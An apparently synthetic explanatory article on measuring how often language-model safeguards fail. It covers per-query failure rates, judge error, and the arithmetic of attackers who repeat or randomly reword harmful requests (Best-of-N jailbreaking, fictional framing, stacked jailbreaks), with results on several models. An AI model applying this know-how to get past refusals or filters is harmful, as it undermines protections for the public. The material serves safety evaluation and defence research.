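# Per-query failure rates of language model safeguards under repeated and shared attack

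## What a per-query failure rate says

A safeguard is anything a company uses to try to stop a large language model it offers to the public from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer. A per-query failure rate is the share of harmful queries on which the safeguards fail when each query goes to the model once.

Developers usually publish the share of queries that a model handled safely, rather than the failure rate. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.1 model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of the policy-breaking requests in its test, a failure rate of 1.24%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, a failure rate of 8.5%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The two companies ran different kinds of test, so these figures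 do not show that Astra fails about seven times as often as Opus 4.1. Anthropic's requests covered a wide range of topics in its usage policy, while OpenAI's were all attempts to get past the safeguards in one field.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests until it declines them. Filters are separate programs, often language models too, that read the incoming query or the outgoing answer and block whatever looks harmful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call refusal training a model-level defence and filters a system-level defence. They favour using both, partly because a model that has stopped refusing can help a user disguise its answer from the filter. Developers also monitor accounts, reviewing past conversations for signs of misuse and acting against the people responsible.

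OpenAI uses all of these for Astra. It also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, so the same query can have a different chance of success depending on who sends it. The company gives the 91.5% figure while describing improvements to the model's own refusals, which suggests, though it does not say so directly, that the filters would stop some of the remaining 8.5%. A per-query figure reflects little of the effect of account monitoring, since much of that monitoring happens after the answer has been sent.

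A developer could bring the failure rate to zero by refusing everything, but then legitimate users would get no help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its filter system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computing bill, which limited its use in practice. Safeguards therefore stop short of refusing everything. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent.

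### Requests, attempts and judges

A request is the harmful thing that someone asks for, whatever the wording. An attempt is one query in pursuit of a request, along with the model's answer to it. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the answer counts as harmful help. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a chain in which an attacker turns the request into a query, the model answers, and the judge returns 1 if the attacker succeeded or 0 if the attacker failed. The per-query failure rate is the mean of these verdicts over a set of requests, with one attempt at each.

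Researchers also call the per-query failure rate ASR@1, the attack success rate at one attempt. More generally, ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so a request counts once however many of its attempts succeed. The per-query rate is instead a share of attempts. Many papers write plain "ASR" for either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that definitions were often too ambiguous for readers to tell which quantity a paper had reported.

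HarmBench, for example, contains 510 harmful requests, called "behaviours", of which 400 are text alone and 110 come with an image. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright, misinformation, harassment and other illegal or harmful activities. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of them for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test, and nobody may tune a method on the 410. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more queries. A language model that the researchers trained as a judge then marks most of the answers, but for copyright, a program checks whether the protected text appears.

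The judge in HarmBench counts an answer as a success for the attacker if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the resulting code would not run. This rule is meant to separate the strength of the safeguards from the competence of the model, but it also means that a recorded safeguard failure does not necessarily cause harm.

Other judges use different criteria for success, which can change the measured rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a translation-based attack on three small open models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a judge that checked only for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% under one that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

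Even a fairly good judge distorts a low rate. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a model fails on 0.1% of queries, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured failure rate is about 1.09%. That is more than ten times the true rate, and nearly all of the flagged answers are false alarms. Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can give them different failure rates when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different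 kinds of mistake on the two.

### Three averages inside one rate

Suppose the judge is perfect. The model's answers vary randomly, so a given request in a given wording has some probability p of getting harmful help. The per-query failure rate is the mean of p over the requests and wordings in the test, so a single reported rate averages over requests, wordings and the randomness of the model's answers.

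The choice of requests can greatly change the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, on which models had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. Many of the requests were for nothing forbidden; one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, the researchers thought one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly permissible. The mix of requests affects the rate even in a carefully made set. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests are for copyrighted material, where attacks seldom meet the strict standard for success, so dropping them would usually raise a model's reported failure rate. Attacks succeed considerably more often on requests that come with a page of specific context than on the rest.

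Wording can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 requests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and took one answer to each. By their stricter judge, the model gave harmful help with none of the requests as originally written, but with 25 of them when the researchers placed all 50 inside one fixed fictional frame. As far as the judge can be trusted, both 0% and 50% are correct per-query failure rates for that model and those requests, so the rate a developer publishes depends on how the testers worded the requests.

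Chance also affects the result, because a language model picks each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. For between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once among refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most probable next word, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small irregularities in the computing hardware and to the judge. Labels varied far more for requests that touched on copyright than for any others, while requests about self-harm got nearly the same label every time.

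HarmBench's standard procedure avoids this by running every model at temperature zero and taking one answer to each query. The results are repeatable and take little compute to produce, but they leave out random sampling, a source of failure that users will encounter whenever the deployed model runs at a higher temperature.

A per-query failure rate averages over different requests and over repeated answers to the same request, so two models with the same rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose two models both have a rate of 1%. Model A has a 1% chance of giving harmful help on each answer, whatever the request. Model B always gives harmful help on one request in a hundred and never on the others. If testers draw requests at random and send each one once, no amount of data will tell the two apart, since each new query has a 1% chance of failure in either case. Resending the failed requests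 would tell them apart, because model A would nearly always refuse the second time and model B never would. The difference matters to anyone who can ask again. After a hundred attempts at each request, model A will have given harmful help at least once on about 63% of requests, and model B on only 1%.

A hypothetical model C refuses every request in 99 of 100 wordings and complies with every request in the other one. If the test samples the wordings evenly, its failure rate is also 1%, but the rate is 100% for somebody who has learned the working phrasing from a friend.

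Real models are mixtures of these, and the mixture can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The average failure rate stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, apart from the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to draw a harmful answer, while others that had almost never drawn one gained a small chance of doing so.

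### What a clean test proves

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short. Suppose that testers draw n queries independently from some population of harmful queries in which the true failure rate is p. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

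(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which is consistent with 1,000 failures in a million similar queries. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A model with a true rate of 0.02%, or 200 failures in a million queries, would get through the 3,000-query test with no failures more often than not. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

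Tests are not normally that large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of these queries are harmless, so the bound does not apply to them. If, for illustration, one query in a thousand were harmful, a billion queries a day would include a million harmful ones, and a developer who had seen no failures in 3,000 trials could not rule out 1,000 failures a day.

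The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Testers who send 300 different requests ten times each get 3,000 answers. All 3,000 count if the failures are like model A's, but if they are like model B's, where a request either always works or never does, the nine repeats of each request add no information and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. By the same reasoning, a run over HarmBench's 410 test requests with no failures would give a bound of about 0.7%, though this treats the requests as a random sample when the researchers picked them by hand.

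The assumption that later queries will be similar to the tested ones matters even more than independence. Jones and colleagues point out that the queries a model receives after release may differ from those in the test and be more likely to cause failures. Increasing n does not fix this, because the bound holds only for the population that the testers sampled. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests of Astra, in which the company checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. Passing these tests is good evidence about those jailbreaks but much weaker evidence about new ones, which is presumably why the company also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

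### For whom the rate is informative

If someone types a harmful question out of curiosity or anger and gives up when refused, the chance that the model helps is roughly the published per-query failure rate, provided that the testers worded their questions as such people do. At Opus 4.1's rate of 1.24%, a million queries like those in Anthropic's test would produce about 12,400 harmful answers. A developer can also use the rate to compare models on the same test. Astra's rise from 59% to 91.5% is a real improvement on OpenAI's set of queries. It is reasonable to report single-turn results of this kind, as Anthropic still did in its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

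A determined attacker chooses queries instead of drawing them at random from the test population. They can reword a request after each refusal, or resend it, and they need only one success, so the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one harmful answer over all the attempts. That chance depends on how p varies from request to request, which the average does not show. Someone who copies a jailbreak that worked for another person may make only one attempt. Their chance of success is the p of that wording, which can be close to 1 even when the model's published failure rate is close to 0.

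## Repeated attempts on the same request

The arithmetic is simplest when an attacker repeats a single request and every attempt has the same chance p of success.

### The chance of at least one success

As in the calculation for a clean test, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once, so the chance of success within N attempts is

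1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 693 attempts, a 63% chance after 1,000 and a 95% chance after about 3,000. For other small values of p, a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. The 3/p figure comes from the same calculation as the 3/n upper bound on p after a test of n attempts with no failures.

If p is ten times smaller, an attacker needs about ten times as long to reach the same chance of success. At p = 0.1%, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts, or 50 minutes for a program that sends one attempt a second. At p = 0.01%, it takes a little over eight hours.

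The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p stays constant and that nobody cuts the attacker off before attempt N. Real attacks can violate all three assumptions. An attacker who adapts each attempt to earlier answers may raise p along the way, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such attacks. A company can lower p by fixing a weakness, or it can close the attacker's account (covered in a later section). The value of p is also specific to one request. Using a published average rate instead will overstate success across a varied set of requests, as the next section explains.

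The formula still holds if the attacker draws a new wording at random for each attempt, with p as the average over wordings. Some wordings work better than others, but every attempt has the same chance of success before its wording is drawn.

### Best-of-N sampling on the models of 2024

In Best-of-N sampling, an attacker sends random variations of one request until one succeeds or the N attempts run out. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 159 of HarmBench's text requests, leaving out copyright requests and those that come with a page of context. For each attempt, a program made small random changes to the request's letters, such as misspellings and stray capitals, that left it readable. The program stopped when the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged an answer, or after 10,000 attempts. It ignored earlier refusals, so for any one request the set-up is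 close to what the formula describes.

The researchers then read the flagged answers themselves. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they report that most successes were comprehensive. When they overruled the judge, they counted the request as a failure, although the program had stopped early and a later attempt might have worked. They think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N, so some of the final figures are probably a little low.

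When the researchers made each request once, in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one of the 159 requests (0.6%). With random variations in the wording, it did so on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000, compared with 89% for GPT-4o within 10,000. The table gives the share of requests on which each model gave harmful help and the combined cost of running the model and the judge.

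| Model | 100 attempts | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 81% | 85% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

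Hughes and colleagues ran one long attack on each request, then resampled the recorded attempts in random order to estimate how a typical shorter attack would have done at smaller N. An attack that succeeded at attempt 400 therefore counts as about a quarter of a success at N = 100.

On the GPT and Claude models, more than half of the successful attacks came within the first 100 attempts. Raising the success rate on GPT-4o from 49% to 89% took 100 times as many attempts and 100 times as much money, because the easier requests succeed first. The same requests tended to be hard to get past every model, with rank correlations between models mostly from 0.6 to 0.8.

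Hughes and colleagues also attacked two models with extra protection. One used circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a similar model without the protection. The other was Cygnet, a system from the company Gray Swan that adds undisclosed defences to circuit breakers. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet, but the figure rose to 67% after the researchers changed the general instructions sent with each request. A person had studied the defence and raised p with less effort than blind repetition would have taken. In 90% of the answers that the judge flagged, Cygnet's protection activated only after the model had written something harmful.

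Random variation worked much better than repeating a request in the same words. The researchers also sent each unaltered request 500 times, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro the variations succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests. They report gains of 22 times and 3.5 times for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is unclear which gain belongs to which model. The same passage lists success rates at 500 attempts of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Sonnet, roughly the reverse of the cost figures in the table. The table is almost certainly right, since the attack had succeeded on only 63% of requests to Sonnet by 1,000 attempts.

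The attack also worked with pictures of the written request and recordings of someone speaking it, when the program varied the look of the text or the sound of the recording over as many as 7,200 attempts. Pictures had a lower success rate than text on every model. Their rate was 56% on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text, and ranged across the models from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. Speech had a success rate of 71% on OpenAI's voice service and 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini rate was over ten points higher than for text, so a figure for text alone can make a model look safer than it is.

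An attacker can raise p before making repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues added an existing jailbreak to each request. The jailbreak alone worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they also varied the requests at random, a few hundred attempts with the jailbreak achieved as much as 6,000 without it.

When the researchers sent the successful variations again, 100 times each, they got harmful help only about 20% of the time. By type of input, the rate was 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. This is still far higher than the success rate of a fresh variation on any request that had taken hundreds of attempts, so the search had found variations that were better than average. But the researchers found no link between the kind of change and the content of the request. When they showed the models lists of successful and failed variations, the models could not tell the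 two apart.

These results are all for models from 2024, so the percentages in the table are not estimates for the models that companies sell in late 2026. The conference version of the paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), adds that the attack also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Outsiders are not free to repeat the experiment on the newest commercial models, because doing so would break the providers' terms of service. This is partly why Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, and Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked only open models, which anyone can download and run.

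### Whether each attempt is new

The formula applies only when repeated attempts can produce different results. If a model always gives the same answer to the same query, sending that query 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. In Hughes and colleagues' tests at temperature zero, sending an unaltered text request 500 times barely raised the success rate above that of sending it once, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Randomly varying the request still worked at temperature zero. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate was less than one percentage point lower than at temperature one on Claude 3 Opus, and 28 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

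Commercial models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models at that setting, ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is unclear how much this variation would help an attacker, since a different answer may be the same refusal in other words.

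Even when the model's answers vary, trying a new wording usually adds more than repeating the old one. If one wording in 100 gets harmful help 20% of the time and the other 99 never do, a randomly drawn wording has a 0.2% chance of working on a single attempt. Drawing a new wording for each of 1,000 attempts gives an 86% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance, because 99 times out of 100 that wording never works. Biroli proves that, in general, repeating one randomly chosen wording never does better on average than drawing new ones for the same number of attempts.

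Testers can easily mistake copies of a single attempt for repeated attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on open models, using 100 HarmBench requests and 100 attempts at each. One attack altered the request at random every time. The other put the request inside a fixed disguise, so all 100 queries were identical, and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 disguised attempts at each request were therefore effectively one attempt, with slight differences caused by batch processing. Nobody could have seen this by reading the saved answers, because the model had actually generated each one. Zhang and colleagues found the mistake, raised the temperature to one for both attacks and ran everything again.

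The usual way of drawing an attack-scaling curve does not reveal such a mistake either. Testers save M answers to a request, of which k are harmful, and work out the chance that N answers picked at random from the M include at least one harmful one:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one harmful answer among 100, for example, the chance at N = 50 is 50%. The calculation is exact for the saved answers however they came about. If they are all copies of one attempt, it still gives a smooth curve, but the curve no longer describes what an attacker would experience.

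Zhang and colleagues recommend a check that takes one line of code. It counts the distinct answers among the N attempts at each request, takes the median over the requests, and divides by N. After the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio is not always a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same stock refusal each time. Nor does a high ratio prove much alone, since a model that will never help with a request may refuse it in 100 different wordings and score 1. The check can detect copied attempts, but it cannot show that the attempts were independent.

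With the mistake corrected, repetition had a large effect. One defence, SAGE, makes the model assess each request before answering it. On a small Llama model, disguised requests got past SAGE on 4.7% of single attempts, but 67 of the 100 requests got past it at least once within 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to SAGE's design, in which the model generates its assessment along with its answer and so makes a new safety decision on each attempt. Resending a blocked request would not get it past a separate filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

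The share of attempts that a defence stops can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and a separate filter stopped 95.6%, so SAGE's per-query failure rate was about twenty times lower. Yet the attacker got harmful help on 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and on 10 under the filter. Of the 10,000 attempts in each test, about 20 got past SAGE and about 440 got past the filter, but the 20 were spread over at least as many requests as the 440.

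### Whether each success is real

A judge grades each of these answers, so its errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as the model's do. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and the model never helps with the request, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers will therefore record a false success on 63% of such requests after 1,000 attempts, and on practically all of them after 10,000.

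When N is large, missed successes distort the results less than false alarms do. If a judge catches only 30% of the harmful answers, the attack seems to need about three times as many attempts as it does, but a request that the model never helps with stays at zero. False alarms push the measured success rate towards 100% for every request, even one the model never helps with. To keep false alarms to 5% of such requests over 10,000 attempts, f would have to be about five in a million, and confirming that by the 3/n rule would take almost 600,000 harmless answers judged without an error. Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the flagged answers, of which there were at most 159 per attack on a model because their program stopped at the first flag for each request.

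Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests without such a stopping rule, and their results depended heavily on the choice of judge. They put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any successes. They then collected 100 answers to each request at an ordinary temperature. The share of requests judged successful was 100% with the judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with their stricter judge.

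The 100% means only that every request drew at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers by hand and put the success rate at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate because it depended on one author's judgment of what counted as a success. If this estimate is roughly right, repeating the requests without a jailbreak raised the success rate from zero to about two in five, and more than half of the successes reported by the crudest judge, which checked only for refusal phrases, were false.

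Biroli's audit gives a more careful measurement. He attacked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 random variations of each, collecting four million answers. In most of his tests, he varied the numbers the model uses to represent the words of a request. Ordinary customers of commercial services cannot do this, so his success rates do not carry over to those services. The problem with judges, however, also applies there. On another 12 million answers from the same model, the Granite Guardian program flagged 4.4% as harmful, while HarmBench's own judge flagged 0.3%.

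Human readers then labelled 500 of the four million answers without seeing either program's result. After Biroli set aside 37 doubtful cases and weighted the rest to match the full collection, only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, against 79% of those HarmBench flagged. The 95% intervals, 9% to 23% and 70% to 86%, do not overlap. Of the answers both programs flagged, 88% were harmful.

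In exchange for this precision, HarmBench's judge misses more harmful answers. Of the harmful answers that at least one program had flagged, it caught 30% and Granite caught 85%. Of the 96 answers the readers checked that both programs had passed, 3 were harmful. At that rate, roughly 120,000 of the 3.8 million or so answers that both passed would be harmful, compared with about 30,000 harmful answers that at least one program caught. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three answers, and the readers counted partial or garbled help as harmful. Still, HarmBench's 0.3% may be well below the true per-query failure rate, even though most of its flags are right.

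Granite's false alarms were spread unevenly across requests. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 audited answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. These requests determine the shape of an attack-scaling curve at large N, and real successes on them are rare while false alarms accumulate with more attempts. After 10,000 attempts, Granite had recorded a success on all 400 requests and HarmBench on 395, but both had flagged the same answer for only 361. A tester using Granite alone would conclude that every request eventually produces a harmful answer, while one who required both judges to agree would find that about a tenth had not.

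Real successes also differ in how useful the answers are. Zhang and colleagues had their judge regrade the harmful answers and keep only those with specific details someone could act on. Under SAGE, this reduced the number of successful requests from 67 to 24 on the Llama model and from 15 to one on Gemma. Hughes and colleagues' looser rule, which accepts any relevant information, would presumably give a higher count on the same answers.

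### One success or every success

ASR@N counts a request as a success if at least one of N attempts succeeds. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which counts a jailbreak only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^k. When p is 50%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. As the number of attempts grows, ASR@N approaches the share of requests on which the attack has any chance of working, while the stricter measure approaches the share on which it never fails.

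They tested four attacks on five open models, with language models as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 96% to 80%. These drops came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on the same answer. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, requiring ten verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. Hughes and colleagues' reuse figure of about 20% is better evidence of how often a jailbreak works again, since they collected new answers from the model.

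Repeated verdicts help remove the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. A judge that always mistakes a certain kind of garbled answer for harmful help will do so on every repeat, and setting its temperature to zero makes the mistake repeatable without correcting it.

The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. "At least one" is correct for somebody who wants one set of instructions, even if the query that produced them would usually fail when sent again. "Every try" is closer to what matters for an attacker who needs a long series of harmful answers without a single refusal. At a 20% chance of success per query, ten queries in a row would all succeed about one time in ten million. But an attacker who can ask again after each refusal needs only five attempts per answer on average, or about 50 for all ten answers, so a jailbreak's unreliability is a real obstacle only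 if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

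## Why each request gives way quickly and the average slowly

If each attempt at a request has a fixed chance p of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This shrinks exponentially as N grows, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. If the chance is 5% after 300 attempts, it is 0.25% after 600 and about 0.01% after 900.

Across a whole set of requests, the share still unbroken falls much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance p of giving way on each attempt. In the 2024 Best-of-N tests, GPT-4o mini had given no harmful help on 15% of requests after 1,000 attempts, and on 5% after 10,000. With the same p for every request, almost none would have been left unbroken at 10,000.

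The slow decline roughly follows a power law, in which a quantity shrinks by the same factor each time N is multiplied by ten. Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves with

−log ASR@N ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. When ASR@N is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is almost equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests still unbroken. Brown and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2024 with repeated attempts at maths problems, so it has nothing to do with jailbreaks in particular. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how an average of exponential curves could turn into a power law.

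The researchers first plotted each request and each maths problem separately, and the curves fell exponentially. This is weaker confirmation than it looks. For the maths problems, they estimated each curve from the number of successes among the saved attempts, a method that produces a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. For the jailbreaks, the program stopped at the first success, so the data gave little information about the shape of any one curve. The better reason to expect exponential decline is that the attempts were close to independent.

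### Easy requests go first

The average gives way more slowly than each request does because p differs from request to request. Suppose p is 2% for half of the requests and 0.001% for the other half. The average, which is the per-query failure rate, is about 1%. With p set to 1%, the simple formula predicts success on over 99.9% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

The true figure is about 50.5%. On an easy request, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is about two in a billion, so the attacker succeeds on nearly all of the easy half. On a hard request, 1,000 attempts give only a 1% chance of success. Increasing the number of attempts to 10,000 raises the overall figure to only 55%.

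Applying the average rate to every request here greatly overestimates how many give way within 1,000 attempts, and it also overestimates how many attempts the easy ones need. For an even chance of success, an attacker would need 69 attempts at p = 1%, but needs 34 for an easy request and about 69,000 for a hard one.

The success rate falls during the attack because easy requests tend to break first, not because any request becomes harder. At the start, half of the requests are easy, and the next attempt succeeds on about 1% of all requests. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all the unbroken requests are hard, and the next attempt succeeds on about 0.001% of them.

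The average correctly predicts the total number of harmful answers. If the attacker made all 1,000 attempts at every request, without stopping after a success, the requests would produce about ten harmful answers each on average. But an easy request would produce about 20 and a hard one about 0.01. ASR@N counts each request only once, so the extra successes on easy requests don't raise it. Putting the average into the simple formula therefore overstates ASR@N at every N above 1, unless all the requests have the same p.

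Feng and colleagues show that the simple formula is right for an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and would be satisfied with harmful help on any of them. Each attempt then has the average chance of success, and in the two-group example this attacker has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the chance of success on each attempt is the p of that request.

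For the same reason, two fixes that lower the average failure rate equally can have very different effects on ASR@N. Suppose one fix lowers p on every easy request from 2% to 1%, and another makes half of the easy requests as difficult as the hard ones. Both cut the average failure rate to about 0.5%. The first leaves ASR@1,000 at 50.5%, because an attacker with 1,000 attempts is still almost certain to succeed on a request with a p of 1%. The second lowers it to about 26%. A large increase in ASR@N can also barely change the average. If p on the hard requests rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, the average would rise from 1.00% to 1.05%, but ASR@1,000 would rise from 50.5% to about 82%.

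The table compares four sets of requests, each with an average p of about 1%. The third set uses a Beta distribution, explained below.

| How p varies between requests | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 9.4% | 56.9% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.3, β = 30 | 8.3% | 35.8% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
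| 2% for half, 0.001% for half | 9.2% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 54.8% |

The four sets are hard to tell apart at ten attempts, but by 1,000 attempts one attacker has succeeded on nearly every request and another on only half.

### What produces a power law

Two groups of requests produce a curve that rises, levels off and rises again. A steady power law requires requests at every level of difficulty. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below 0.01% is half the share below 0.1%, and the share below 0.001% is half of that, then each tenfold increase in attempts halves the number still unbroken.

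Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt chances, which describes how thickly the requests are spread around each value of p. The average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). In symbols, for some constant C,

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) for small p, if and only if −log ASR@N ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b) for large N.

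Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a positive whole number n. Recovering the density from the curve requires some mild conditions, in particular that f is well behaved near zero and that no group of requests has p exactly zero.

The proof in the other direction is short in outline. The share of requests still unbroken is the average of (1 − p)^N over all of them:

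1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

When N is large, requests with p well above 1/N contribute almost nothing, so only the density near zero matters. There, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). Replacing f(p) with C × p^(b−1) and writing u for Np turns the integral into

C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.

The remaining integral runs from zero to infinity and no longer contains N. Its value is Γ(b), by the definition of the gamma function.

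The exponent b therefore describes how common very hard requests are. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero and the unbroken share falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does for the evenly spread set in the table. If b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero, so the unbroken share falls more slowly. If b is above 1, hard requests become rarer as p approaches zero.

For text attacks in the Best-of-N data, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, so every model that followed a power law had a concentration of hard requests. With an exponent of 0.492, ten times as many attempts cut −log ASR@N to about a third, consistent with the drop in unbroken requests from 15% to 5% on GPT-4o mini. With an exponent of 0.256, the same increase cut it only to 55% of its earlier value.

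Schaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the measured single-attempt chances had the shape the theorem requires. They fitted a flexible distribution to these chances, calculated the exponent it implied, and compared this with the exponent fitted directly to the average curve. The two exponents agreed closely for the maths problems and less closely for the jailbreaks. The researchers suspect the difference arose because data collection for each jailbreak request stopped at the first success.

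It is less clear why p is spread this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in a result that shows a neat pattern such as a power law. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent partly reflects how the designers chose the requests. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that the constants they fit apply only to one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

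### The Beta distribution, worked through

To get a formula for the whole curve, Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with two adjustable numbers, α and β. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

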